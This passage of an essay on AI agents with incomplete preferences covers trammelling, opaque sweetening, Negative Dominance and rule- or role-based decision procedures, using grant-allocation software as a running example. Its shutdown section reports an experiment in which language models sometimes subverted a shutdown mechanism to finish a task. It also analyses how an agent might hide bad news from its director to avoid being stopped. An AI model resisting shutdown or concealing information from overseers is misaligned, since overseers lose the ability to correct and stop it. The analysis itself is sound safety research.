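He also proves a limit on trammelling. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many choices it faces, it can still pick arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. If library grants form one class and clinic grants another, the agent remains free to choose either the best library grant or the best clinic grant.

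This result doesn't apply to Wang's design, which has no such classes. Both models rank a $12,000 library grant above A and above B, so the agent can compare that grant with each of them but still can't compare A with B. Trammelling can then remove most of a gap. At first the agent has no preference between B and any library grant between $9,000 and $11,000. If it turns down $10,900 for the library to take B, it must refuse every smaller library grant from then on, and only the range from $10,900 to $11,000 remains open. An expected-utility maximiser that valued the clinic grant at $10,950 would behave almost the same way. A designer could limit trammelling by clearing the record when a new grant comes up, since turning down the library this year needn't affect next year's budget.

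The results also leave out cases that combine unforeseen options with chance events. For agents that know what choices lie ahead, Petersen relies mainly on the argument about permitted and actual choices, though he thinks the formal results can be adapted to such agents. He assumes throughout that the agent's underlying preferences stay the same, so the proofs don't cover training that changes them. The proofs also guarantee only that some gaps survive, and these may not include the useful ones.

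### Whether the agent has a reason to become coherent

The contract gives a short-sighted committee a reason to change, because every member gains. Katja Grace has questioned whether incoherent agents have such a reason in general. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. She has no objection to selling an apple for $2 and buying it back for $1, which gains her a dollar, or to doing the reverse, which loses her one. By repeating these trades, she can reach any amount of money. If every amount is implicitly worth the same to her, Grace argues, she can justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more so. Grace isn't sure that all incoherence spreads this far, and her impression is that people do tend to become more coherent over time.

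One answer is that agents usually care about where they end up. Someone who has paid to go round a preference cycle can see that she is back where she started, with less money. This seems a good reason to give up cyclic preferences. It is a much weaker reason to rank options she considers incommensurable, because keeping a record of the options she has declined already prevents such losses.

Other agents can also add pressure by exploiting incoherence, but *Agency and Coherence* points out that this pressure is weaker for machine-learning models, which developers generally train in isolation.

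Even if an agent becomes coherent, it could do so in many ways. An example from AI Impacts suggests that it will probably end up close to where it started. A creature that always values a red ball at 12 blue balls is very similar to one that values them inconsistently, except that it wastes a little less. For Wang's software, any fixed exchange rate between 0.9 and 1.1 would be a nearby completion, so the choice makes little difference. The choice could matter enormously when the gap is wide, such as one between being shut down and staying on. Wentworth and Lorell treat the choice of completion as a bargaining problem and don't predict the result.

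Thornley admits that an agent may also have no reason to keep its gaps. It will usually resist losing a preference for X over Y, because it would then choose Y in cases where it now wants X. But if it closed a gap by coming to prefer the library to the clinic, it would still choose only grants it already found acceptable. He has suggested training agents to value their current pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on this.

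### Signs of a gap

Several choices together can show whether an agent is picking arbitrarily or has completed its preferences. Researchers have begun to test trained agents this way.

- Offer A and B repeatedly in fresh sessions. An agent that picks arbitrarily may vary its choice, while one that strictly prefers B should keep choosing it. Variation could also mean indifference, and an agent with a gap might choose B every time out of habit.
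- Run the small improvement test in both directions. An agent with a gap may sometimes choose B over A+ and sometimes choose A over B+.
- Charge a small fee to change the odds of getting A or B. An agent that strictly prefers one will pay if the fee is low enough. An agent with a gap won't pay in either direction, even after a small improvement to one of the options.
- Let the agent give up A for B and then offer it A−. If it refuses, clear its record and offer A− and B again. An agent that was only following its record may now take A−, while one that has come to prefer the clinic will still choose B.

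## Choose under risk without a single utility function

Most of the foundation's choices involve risk, since a builder may go bankrupt or the clinic may fail to find a nurse. An agent with a gap between the library and the clinic has no single set of utilities to average, so it needs another way to rank lotteries. Two natural ideas for ranking them conflict.

### Two boxes and a coin

The philosopher Caspar Hare raised the problem known as opaque sweetening in *Take the sugar* (2010). In a version with grants, a donor tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes holds A, the $10,000 library grant, and which holds B, the $10,000 clinic grant. She then adds $500 to whichever grant is in the left box. The agent must choose a box without knowing how the coin landed.

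| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A+ | B+ |
| Right box | B | A |

Suppose the agent has no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A. Wang's two reward models produce this pattern, because B+ is worth 11,550 library dollars in one model and 9,450 in the other, while A is worth 10,000 in both.

Both boxes give each project a half chance of a grant, but the grant in the left box is $500 larger whichever project gets it. That seems to be a decisive reason to take the left box. But however the coin landed, the agent doesn't prefer the grant in the left box to the one in the right box, so the agent also seems free to take either.

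In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody presents the conflict as four principles that can't all be true of an agent with gaps. Let L be the left box before the donor adds the $500, so it holds A on heads and B on tails.

- Neutrality: an agent should be indifferent between options that offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities. So it should be indifferent between L and the right box.
- Strict Dominance: an agent should prefer an option whose outcome it prefers in every state. So it should prefer the left box to L.
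- Sensitivity to Sweetening: an agent that prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z should prefer X to Z. So it should prefer the left box to the right one.
- Never Worse: if there is no state in which the agent prefers Y's outcome to X's, rationality doesn't require it to prefer Y to X. So it need not prefer the left box.

The debate is mostly about Neutrality and Never Worse. Hare, Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz defend principles like Neutrality and take the left box. Miriam Schoenfield, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defend principles like Never Worse and allow either box.

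### The case for allowing either box

The agent knows that if it looked inside both boxes, it would not prefer the left one, so it is hard to see why it should be required to prefer the left one now.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Tomi Francis and Johan Gustafsson reply that an agent shouldn't always copy the attitudes of its better-informed self. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent knows it would prefer one of them if it saw how the coin landed, but until then it should be indifferent. A defender could say that an agent may copy only a lack of preference, but would then need to explain why that attitude is special.

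Schoenfield's version of the argument appeals to the purpose of choosing. If an agent ultimately cares about outcomes, a rule that requires it to take the left box seems to require a choice that can't get it an outcome it prefers. Francis and Gustafsson show that a cycle results if we conclude from this that any state in which the agent prefers neither outcome should count for neither option. Suppose someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, white or blue.

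| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | A+ | B | A |
| J2 | A | A+ | B |
| J3 | B | A | A+ |

J1 has a better outcome than J2 if the ball is red, and the agent has no preference between their outcomes otherwise. So if the agent ignores the states where it has no preference, it prefers J1 to J2. It likewise prefers J2 to J3, because J2 is better if the ball is white. And it prefers J3 to J1, because J3 is better if the ball is blue, even though all three gambles offer the same grants at the same odds.

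Never Worse itself doesn't produce this cycle, because it only permits the agent to lack a preference. But it supports choosing the right box less than it seems to. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* points out that two options can "dominate" each other in this sense, which can't happen with ordinary dominance. Here, neither box is ever worse than the other, and the left has an extra $500.

### The case for the left box

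Someone who accepts Never Worse will reject Neutrality, so Francis and Gustafsson derive what they need from less disputed principles. Let N be the outcome in which neither project gets anything, and consider four gambles on the same ball.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | A | B | N |
| K2 | N | B | A |
| K3 | B | N | A |
| K4 | B | A | N |

K1 and K2 differ only in whether red or blue brings the library grant (A) instead of nothing (N). A is at least as good as N in every way the agent cares about, so incommensurability can't be a reason to care which colour brings it. The agent should therefore be indifferent between K1 and K2. The same argument applies to K2 and K3, which differ by a swap of B and N, and to K3 and K4, which differ by another swap of A and N. By transitivity, the agent should be indifferent between K1 and K4.

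K1 and K4 both yield nothing on blue. Under Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, an agent can ignore any state in which two options have the same outcome. Only red and white remain, and they are equally likely. One option gives A on red and B on white, and the other gives B on red and A on white. The agent should be indifferent between these options, which have the same structure as L and the right box. Adding $500 to L improves it in both states, so the agent should prefer the left box.

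A defender of incommensurability can accept this argument. Someone who wants to allow choosing either box must give up transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or the claim about swapping a grant with nothing. Giving up that last claim would be strange, because it would let an agent with no interest in colours care which colour brings a library grant. Doody thinks that supporters of principles like Never Worse should reject transitivity, though he warns that this may expose them to a money pump.

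The engineering case for the left box is simpler. Suppose 1,000 donors each offer the agent a pair of boxes, with a separate coin toss for each pair. Always taking the left box adds $500 to every grant, or $500,000 in total. As long as neither heads nor tails comes up more than 2.7 times as often as the other, the combined grants from the left boxes are preferable to those from the right boxes under both of Wang's models. An agent that picks boxes arbitrarily forgoes about half of that $500,000.

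But ranking lotteries by expected value also has awkward results. In a version of Doody's case with larger sums, the agent can pay $50 to take the left box, which leaves $450 of the extra money. Or it can roll a die for free, taking the right box on a 1 and the left box, with the full $500, on any other number. If it rolls 2 to 6, the same project gets $50 more than if the agent had paid. If it rolls a 1, it funds a different project without the extra $450, and it has no preference between this result and the result of paying. So rolling is never worse than paying and has a five-in-six chance of being better.

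An agent following either of Wang's models would still pay. The odds of a library or clinic grant are the same either way, and the average extra payment is about $417 with the die and $450 without it. Doody thinks anyone who accepts this should explain why paying seems unnecessary. One possible explanation is that rolling a 1 costs the agent $450 but also changes the project, and the gap between the projects hides the loss. An agent that required only the left box in the original puzzle wouldn't have to pay, since paying gives up any chance of A+ or B+.

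### Negative Dominance

Another objection applies to representing preferences by sets of utility functions. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The principle allows the agent to prefer the left box, because A+ is better than A.

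Wang's design violates it in other cases. Suppose the agent can either give $5,100 to each project or toss a coin between A and B. The first model values the split at 10,710 library dollars and the coin toss at an average of 10,500. The second values them at 9,690 and 9,500. Both models rank the split higher, so the agent prefers it to the coin toss. But the agent has a gap between the split and A, which the second model ranks higher, and between the split and B, which the first model ranks higher.

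Lederman argues for Negative Dominance on the ground that people end up with only one of a lottery's outcomes, not the lottery itself. If the agent wouldn't prefer the split to either grant, he sees no basis for preferring it to a chance of getting one of them. He proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, given some natural constraints. He also constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens Independence. So if rationality requires Negative Dominance, an agent that gives up completeness may also have to give up Independence, another von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom.

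Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. Suppose a job offers a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and holidays linearly would presumably take the certain package, even without preferring it to either possible result of the toss. This seems right. Averages matter when people decide whether to accept a risk, even though nobody actually receives the average.

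In *Share the Sugar* (later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use Negative Dominance to argue that values are not incomparable in many of the ways philosophers have claimed. Suppose life as an artist is incomparable with life as a banker, even if the artist earns $1,000 more. Two people, Patricia and Paul, face one of two lotteries.

| | Heads | Tails |
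|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Patricia is an artist, Paul a banker | Patricia is a banker, Paul an artist |
| Second lottery | Both are artists, and Patricia earns $1,000 more | Both are bankers |

Both lotteries give each person an even chance of either career. The second also gives Patricia more money if she becomes an artist, so her prospects are better and Paul's are equally good. Under a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good, the second lottery is therefore better overall.

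But whether both people are artists or both are bankers, the result differs from each outcome of the first lottery in only one person's career, apart from the $1,000. If the two careers are incomparable, these outcomes presumably are too, and an extra $1,000 doesn't change that. No outcome of the second lottery is then better than any outcome of the first, so by Negative Dominance the second lottery isn't better. The two principles contradict each other, and one way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that the careers are incomparable.

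The proof also assumes that incomparability between one person's possible lives makes the corresponding outcomes incomparable, and that a small enough improvement or worsening won't remove the incomparability. A defender of incomparability could hardly object to either assumption in this case, so they must reject Personal Good or Negative Dominance. Of the three authors, Spears takes the result as an argument against incomparability, Lederman gives up Negative Dominance, and Tarsney gives up Personal Good.

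Some egalitarians reject Personal Good because it can favour a lottery that is sure to leave people unequal. Personal Good and Negative Dominance also conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even when all the outcomes are comparable, so at least one of the principles presumably has exceptions. But neither consideration has much to do with incomparability, and Tarsney and colleagues think defenders of incomparability would more naturally give up Negative Dominance.

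They propose a weaker replacement. One lottery is better than another only if, under every admissible way of filling in the missing comparisons, some outcome of the better lottery is better than some outcome of the other, though not necessarily the same outcome each time. If being an artist is at least as good as being a banker, the outcome with two artists is better than either outcome of the first lottery. Otherwise, the outcome with two bankers is better than either. The weaker principle therefore allows the second lottery to be better overall. Wang's design also satisfies this principle when it chooses the split, because the first model ranks the split above A and the second ranks it above B. But Never Worse, applied to lotteries, implies Negative Dominance, so anyone who gives up Negative Dominance can no longer rely on Never Worse to allow the right box.

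### Small risks to a higher priority

An agent that gives keeping the clinic open lexical priority over library money can rank all these lotteries, but the clinic's chance of staying open will decide nearly every choice between them. When outcomes are certain, the library often matters, because the clinic stays open whichever grant the agent makes. Under risk, however, almost any decision slightly changes the clinic's chances, for example by attracting a donor's attention or blocking a road with building work.

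If the agent estimates that the clinic will close with a probability of 0.002001 under one plan and 0.002000 under another, it must choose the second, even if the first gives the library $10 million more. Exact ties are rare, so library money almost never affects its decisions. Its forecasts won't be accurate to one part in a million, so many of its decisions depend on estimation errors. It would also spend the whole library budget on a slightly better forecast if that reduced the risk at all.

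One remedy is to ignore differences in risk below some threshold, such as one in a million. As with Tversky's rule, this can produce a cycle unless the agent sorts risks into fixed bands. With or without bands, it violates Independence, because mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the difference between them and can push it below the threshold.

For example, suppose plan X gives the library $10,500 but carries a 1.5-in-a-million risk of closing the clinic, while plan Y gives the library $10,000 with no risk. The agent chooses Y. Now suppose its choice will take effect only if a coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the clinic stays open and the library gets $10,000. Choosing X then adds a risk of only 0.75 in a million, which the agent ignores, so it chooses X. If the coin lands heads, the agent will wish it had chosen Y.

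Small risks also add up. If an agent that approves thousands of payments accepts 100,000 separate risks of 0.9 in a million, the clinic has about an 8.6% chance of closing. The agent ignores each risk, but it would reject the whole series if offered it as a single plan. It has followed a dominated strategy even though nobody exploited it. Applying the threshold to the total risk over a year would prevent this, but the agent would then need to track how much of its allowance it had used. Near the limit, it might refuse a very valuable grant after using the allowance on trivial ones.

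Another remedy is to give the higher level a large but finite weight and leave it imprecise. Suppose the agent has a set of utility functions on which keeping the clinic open is worth anything from $50 million to $5 billion of library money. On every function, it is worse to accept a 1% risk of closure for $100,000 than to refuse, because avoiding that risk is worth at least $500,000. It is better on every function to accept a one-in-a-billion risk for $500, because avoiding that risk is worth at most $5. Avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth between $50 and $5,000, so the agent has a gap between accepting that risk for $500 and refusing it. This design satisfies Independence and has no cycles. However, the clinic no longer has absolute priority, and enough money for the library could justify a serious risk of closure.

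### What a rule for risk needs

To act competently, an agent needs a rule that always permits at least one option. Maximality does this when there are finitely many options and the agent's strict preferences are acyclic. The agent should also take the left box when the only relevant difference is that it contains an extra $500.

A general rule for such cases needs careful wording because the usual definition of stochastic dominance goes wrong when the ranking of outcomes is incomplete, according to a result by Jeffrey Sanford Russell that Tarsney and colleagues cite. Under that definition, one gamble is better than another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to.

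One gamble is a coin toss between A and B, and the other is a coin toss between $12,000 for the library and nothing. The $12,000 grant ranks above both A and B in each of Wang's models. Both gambles have a half chance of yielding something at least as good as A, and the same is true for B, but only the second can yield $12,000. The second gamble therefore ranks higher under the usual definition, even though it leaves both projects with nothing half the time.

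A safer test is to pair each chance of an outcome in one gamble with an equal chance in the other, then check that the favoured gamble's outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. The left box passes because we can pair A+ with A and B+ with B. The $12,000 gamble fails because its half chance of nothing has to be paired with something better.

The rule must also account for how much each project could gain or lose, so that the agent can choose the $5,100 split over the coin toss. If some considerations take priority, the rule must limit what the agent will sacrifice for a tiny improvement in them, and it must assess repeated risks by their combined effect. Expected values calculated with a set of utility functions, each with finite weights, can meet all these conditions without ranking the library against the clinic. A designer who also insists on Negative Dominance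 would have to look for a rule that violates Independence.

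## Specify a decision procedure that does not maximise

A rule for risk is only part of what an engineer has to write down before building an agent without a single utility function. A full specification has six parts:

- Structure: the preferences or reasons with which the agent compares options.
- Permissibility: a test of which available options it may take. At least one option must always pass.
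- Picking: a way to settle on one option when several pass the test.
- The past: the declined options or adopted plans that the agent consults, and when it may forget them.
- Risk: a way to compare lotteries.
- Competence: a standard by which people can tell whether the agent does its job well.

A single utility function settles nearly all of the design of a decision procedure. The agent may take any option with the highest expected utility, break ties arbitrarily, and keep no record of what it has turned down. Its average score shows how well it is doing. Without a utility function, the designer has to decide separately how the agent chooses, how it breaks ties, what it remembers about rejected options, and how to measure its performance.

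We can test the grant software with three choices. When offered A, A+ and B, it should rule out A, because A+ gives the library $500 more, but it may take either A+ or B. If it has swapped A for B, it should refuse to swap B for A−. It should take the left of the donor's two boxes, because that box contains an extra $500 whichever project it funds. Four designs fill in the list differently.

| Part | Set of utilities | Lexicographic utilities | Ranked rules | Roles and practices |
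|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Several utility functions with different weights | One ordered list of utilities | Rules with a partial order of priority | Standards for doing a job well |
| Permissibility | No available option beats it on all the functions | No option has a higher expected list | Some acceptable set of rules supports it | It meets the standards |
| Picking | Coin toss | Needed only for exact ties | Coin toss, or the goals of another module | Conventions of the role |
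| The past | Designer must add a record | No record needed | Corrections to the rules, but not declined options | Commitments already made |
| Risk | Expected value on each function | Expected value of each entry | Left to another module | Designer must add a rule |
| Competence | Misses no gain that all the functions recognise | Highest expected list | Follows the rules and does the task | Good practitioners approve |

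### What optimisers can't identify

Wang argues that agents designed as optimisers fail at the first item on this list because they can't tell when two options are incommensurable. He calls this the Identification Problem. An optimiser that scores options by a weighted sum, as a self-driving car's planner does, ranks every pair. The main alternative is to compute a Pareto front, which contains every option for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

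One of his examples is a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers more widely gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but it takes longer and costs more. The researchers used historical US data to simulate hundreds of allocation policies, and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and other results. Each policy ranks all the patients, for example by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance, so no choice between two patients is hard under any one policy. The researchers left policymakers to choose among the policies on the Pareto front, which are those that no other policy dominates.

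A Pareto front doesn't show which of the remaining choices are hard. If the objectives are money for the library and money for the clinic, a $12,000 library grant and a $50 clinic grant are both on the front, although no trustee would hesitate between them. A and B are on the front too, and would be there whether the trustees had a gap between A and B or were exactly indifferent. Software that chose at random from the front would handle A, A+ and B correctly, but when choosing between the two grants, it would give the clinic $50 half the time instead of giving the library $12,000.

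The problem is what the software compares, not Pareto fronts as such. Suppose the objectives are the scores from Wang's two reward models, where a clinic dollar is worth 1.1 library dollars in one and 0.9 in the other. Both models score the $50 grant far below $12,000, so it drops out, while A+ and B remain. Two options with equal scores in each model show indifference, and two that the models rank in opposite orders show a gap. An ordinary multi-objective optimiser could do this calculation if someone specified the acceptable weightings of the library and the clinic. So the claim that optimisers can't identify incommensurability seems right about how engineers use them, but too strong about what the software can compute.

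A designer can't simply infer gaps from a system's hesitation either. Policy entropy measures how evenly a system spreads its probability over its available actions, but Wang points out that an even spread could also reflect uncertainty or indifference. A language model can say that a choice is hard, but Wang regards this as playing the part of a decision-maker, since the model isn't weighing objectives of its own.

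He thinks the failure matters even when nobody disagrees about values, since the trustees could be certain and unanimous that no exact exchange rate is correct. Wang also expects people to distrust an agent that finds nothing hard. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother, and we would suspect something was wrong with him if he found the choice easy. This argument is weaker because, as Wang admits, people have long been happy to use ordinary software that finds nothing hard.

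### Several reward models and a coin

Wang's remedy is an ensemble of reward models. He takes the idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person in this position to a jury in which each member holds one of the permissible rankings. Wang requires the ensemble's members to be unanimous, rather than combining them by the weighted vote engineers usually use, which would give the agent a preference in nearly every case.

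Robust optimisation looks similar because it also considers a range of weights, but it assumes that one of them is correct and unknown. Robust methods typically choose the option whose worst score is highest, which can depend on the currency used. The worst scores in library dollars are 10,500 for A+ and 9,000 for B, so the software would fund the library. In clinic dollars, they are about 9,545 for A+ and 10,000 for B, so it would fund the clinic. Maximality permits both grants in either currency.

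The ensemble handles A, A+ and B correctly, and it takes the left box if each model ranks lotteries by expected value. But the models contain no record of what the software has declined, so it could still swap A for B and then B for A− by coin toss. The designer has to add a rule such as Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality.

The agent's competence depends on how far apart its models are. Suppose it must choose between $10,000 for the library and a clinic grant that is equally likely to be any amount from $5,000 to $15,000. If a clinic dollar is worth between 0.9 and 1.1 library dollars, the agent has a gap when the clinic grant is between about $9,091 and $11,111, about a fifth of the time. If the range ran from 0.5 to 2, it would have a gap every time, and would toss a coin between $10,000 for the library and $5,100 for the clinic. Someone therefore has to choose the ends of the range,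 and that choice may be as hard to defend as the single exchange rate it replaces.

### Putting shutdown instructions first

For some decisions, a designer may not want any gap. If the foundation's director tells the software to stop, it should stop, however many grants it has yet to pay. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon propose a design for this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Their agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise do its task well.

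They first suppose that the director's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task. The agent's utility is then the sum of a number for shutdown and a number for the task. If the shutdown number favours staying on, the agent has a reason to resist the shutdown instruction, and if it favours shutting down, the agent has a reason to get her to give it. To remedy this, they make the preference about shutdown depend on what the director says, so that shutting down is better when she says "shut down" and staying on is better when she says "don't shut down".

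They then have to decide how much better. Suppose that obeying is worth 50,000 points and each dollar the software pays out is worth one point. If the director tells it to stop while $60,000 in grants is waiting, it scores higher by paying the grants first. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make obedience infinitely more valuable than the task, which violates continuity. They represent this with lexicographic utilities, in which the first number shows whether the agent follows the instruction and the second shows how well it does the task. Stopping scores (1, 0) and paying first scores (0, 60,000), so the software stops however much money is waiting.

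Like the earlier agent that put keeping the clinic open first, this one still maximises a vector, because it always takes the option with the highest expected list of utilities, and it never has a gap. So even with lexical priority, the software needs an exchange rate between the library and the clinic to compare A with B while it is running with the director's approval. A designer could bring back the gap without weakening the shutdown instruction by replacing the second entry in the list with a set of utility functions.

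Obeying instructions is not enough to solve the shutdown problem. Suppose the software scores 1 in the first entry if it obeys an order to stop, or if the director gives no order and it carries on. The second entry is higher when she gives no order, because the software then pays out the grants. It would therefore have a reason to hide bad news that might lead her to stop it. If the designer also scored interference like this as 0 in the first entry, the software would need to recognise interference, and it would give up any amount of grant money to make interference slightly less likely.

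Benavoli and colleagues also want agents to handle incomplete preferences, but for a different reason. In their model, an assistant learns what a person wants from the preferences she reports. If she is fully rational, the assistant always remains under her supervision. If she is not fully rational, it remains under her supervision only when it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants. They prove that if developers force her to choose between answers she can't compare, she will look irrational to the assistant, because she may choose differently on another day. So a form that doesn't let her say "I can't compare these" may weaken the assistant's reason to defer to her.

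They suggest that a language model could give its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, lexical priority over users' requests. Putting an instruction in the system prompt doesn't give it that priority. They describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

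A fixed order of priorities can also be too rigid. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses agents that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues train by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical rewards. Each value has its own reward function, and the agent maximises the reward for the most important value, then the next, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik think this is better than a single reward because reasons come in different kinds. Going for a run can be good for your health and physically uncomfortable, and a single number doesn't show both.

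They object that a fixed order gives each value the same relative importance in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

### A governor that reasons with rules

Rules such as Horty's can include the circumstances in which they apply. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, use his default logic to control an existing AI agent. Their architecture has three modules:

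- The moral module works out from the facts and its rules which types of action are permissible, such as reporting a risk of harm.
- The decision-making module contains the original agent. It proposes a specific step that serves the agent's goals, such as dialling a number.
- The guard checks whether the proposed step belongs to a permissible type, and blocks it if not.

A moral advisor (a person or a committee) watches the results. When the agent does something wrong, the advisor states what it should have done and why, and the moral module changes its rules.

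Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It must protect private information and, with higher priority, follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. His location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module then adds a rule about reporting such risks and ranks it above the privacy rule.

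Suppose the patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. The reporting rule defeats the privacy rule, but nothing ranks it against the rule about the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits the assistant either to report the risk or to respect the request. The decision-making module picks between them, perhaps by considering how serious the danger is or which action would help the assistant provide therapy. This result is uncomfortable because the design is meant to separate moral reasoning from the pursuit of the agent's goals, and here those goals may decide a moral question. The advisor can correct the choice only after the module has made it.

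The same thing happens with the grants. A moral module that has the earlier rules about the broken X-ray machine and the leaking roof, but doesn't rank those rules, permits either grant. If the decision-making module then maximises the money it pays out, it takes A+ over A and B, refuses A− once it has B, and takes the left box. But it would also prefer the library to the clinic if the library grant were only $1 larger. The whole system therefore chooses as if it were indifferent between the projects, even though its moral rules don't rank them.

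Lisa Dargasz's *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes a reinforcement-learning version, which builds on the delivery robot at the narrow bridge. The robot picks at random between unranked duties. If it has a duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that purpose takes control. If it has a duty to avoid something, such as knocking a person off the bridge, a filter removes the dangerous moves and the robot continues its delivery using the remaining moves.

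Two duties conflict when no next move is compatible with both. For example, the agent may be standing beside someone on the bridge when the only way to reach a drowning swimmer is to push past them. If the agent hasn't learned which duty has priority and happens to protect the person on the bridge, a moral judge may tell it that it ought to have rescued the swimmer. The agent will then give rescue priority in later conflicts.

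The agent repeats the random selection at every step and keeps no record of the previous selection. During a long conflict, it could start towards the swimmer, turn back and then start again. Grant software that worked this way could lose $500 by swapping A for B under the clinic rule and then B for A− under the library rule.

Feedback may also rank rules that a designer wants to leave unranked. When the judge objects to a choice, the procedure ranks the neglected rule above the rules that the agent followed, and it never removes a ranking. A trustee who regretted one coin toss could therefore give the clinic priority over the library in every later conflict between the same two rules. If another trustee then made the opposite correction, each rule would rank above the other. By Horty's definitions, each would defeat the other, and the software would act on neither. A developer would have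 to add a check for contradictory advice.

The evidence that these designs work is limited. Dargasz reports promising first tests, in which her agent learned its duties from feedback and acted on them, but she also reports limitations of the architecture. Her moral judge was a program with fixed rules, so the tests show little about how well trustees who sometimes disagree could teach such an agent. Jahn and colleagues point to two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They still plan to measure how much the full architecture reduces performance, how reliably the agent follows its norms and whether it can learn from human overseers.

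GRACE has one advantage that doesn't depend on those results. If it rules out an action, the foundation can see which rules excluded it and dispute them. With an ensemble, the foundation can see only that the models disagreed, unless someone also explains why each model's weights are acceptable.

### Roles and practices

A designer could also describe a job and require the agent to do it well. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with norms for particular roles instead of with people's preferences. A virtue-ethical proposal in *The Gradient*, an online magazine, similarly guides the agent by practices instead of outcomes.

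A good grants officer reads every application, declares conflicts of interest, treats similar applicants alike and keeps her word. She doesn't do this to maximise honesty in the world. If breaking her promise to one applicant would cause five colleagues to keep theirs, she would still have a reason to keep it. A utility function over whole histories could describe her choices, as it could any agent's.

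Software in this role would reject A, because a careful officer wouldn't waste $500 that the library could use. The standards might not settle the choice between A+ and B, but many jobs have conventions for cases like this, such as taking turns, drawing lots in public or referring the decision to a board. These conventions have an advantage over a private coin toss, because applicants can check that the foundation followed them.

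After promising the money to the clinic, the software would also refuse A−. Because its reason would be the promise, it might refuse $15,000 for the library as well. An agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality with Wang's two models would accept the $15,000, because both models rank it above B. The better response depends on whether the clinic has started to rely on the money.

Role norms are less helpful for decisions about risk. A prudent officer would take the left box, but a norm of prudence doesn't settle whether the software should accept a one-in-a-million risk of closing the clinic to gain another $500. The designer would have to add a rule, perhaps based on a set of utility functions. Competence is also harder to measure, because it depends on what good officers think of the software's decisions, and their judgements cost more to collect than an automatic score.

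Wang objects that role norms can make options incommensurable. An officer should help the people in greatest need and also give neglected applicants a fair chance, and these norms may favour different grants. Roles therefore don't remove hard choices, but they can include a procedure for dealing with them. He also thinks that alternatives to learning from preferences tend to rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic. That is a reasonable concern about a system that millions of people use, but it also applies to his ensemble, since somebody has to decide which weightings are permissible.

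### Picking, deferring and resolving

A coin or a convention selects an option but leaves the agent without a preference. Wang thinks people can sometimes resolve a hard choice, which means forming a preference through deliberation without learning new facts. If Sartre's student decides to fight after deliberating, he changes what kind of person he is, which he wouldn't do by tossing a coin. Wang calls AI agents' inability to resolve hard choices the Resolution Problem, and expects it to remain even if engineers solve the Identification Problem.

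Wang argues that an agent can resolve a hard choice only by changing its own objectives, and that no known technology lets AI agents do this as people do. Some systems can modify their reward functions, but they do so under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. Wang relies on expert opinion for this claim about current technology and doesn't claim to prove it. It is also unclear how much the origin of the rules should matter, since people learn much of how they deliberate from parents and teachers.

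Suppose the grant software rereads the foundation's charter and decides that a clinic dollar should be worth at least 1.06 library dollars. B is then worth at least 10,600 library dollars, so the software prefers it to A+. A trustee who saw only this new preference could not tell whether the software had discovered what the foundation values or made a commitment of its own. If the charter already implied the figure, the software only discovered it, and the choice was not hard in Wang's sense. If the charter left the figure open, the software made a commitment, much as Chang thinks people do when their reasons don't settle a choice.

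Wang doesn't conclude that developers should build agents that can resolve hard choices. Such agents might adopt goals that conflict with people's, and their decisions would probably be harder to interpret. People may also want to keep some value trade-offs for themselves. The danger is greater if designers rely on gaps in an agent's preferences for safety, because an agent that can revise its objectives to close the gap between the library and the clinic might also close a gap between shutting down and staying on.

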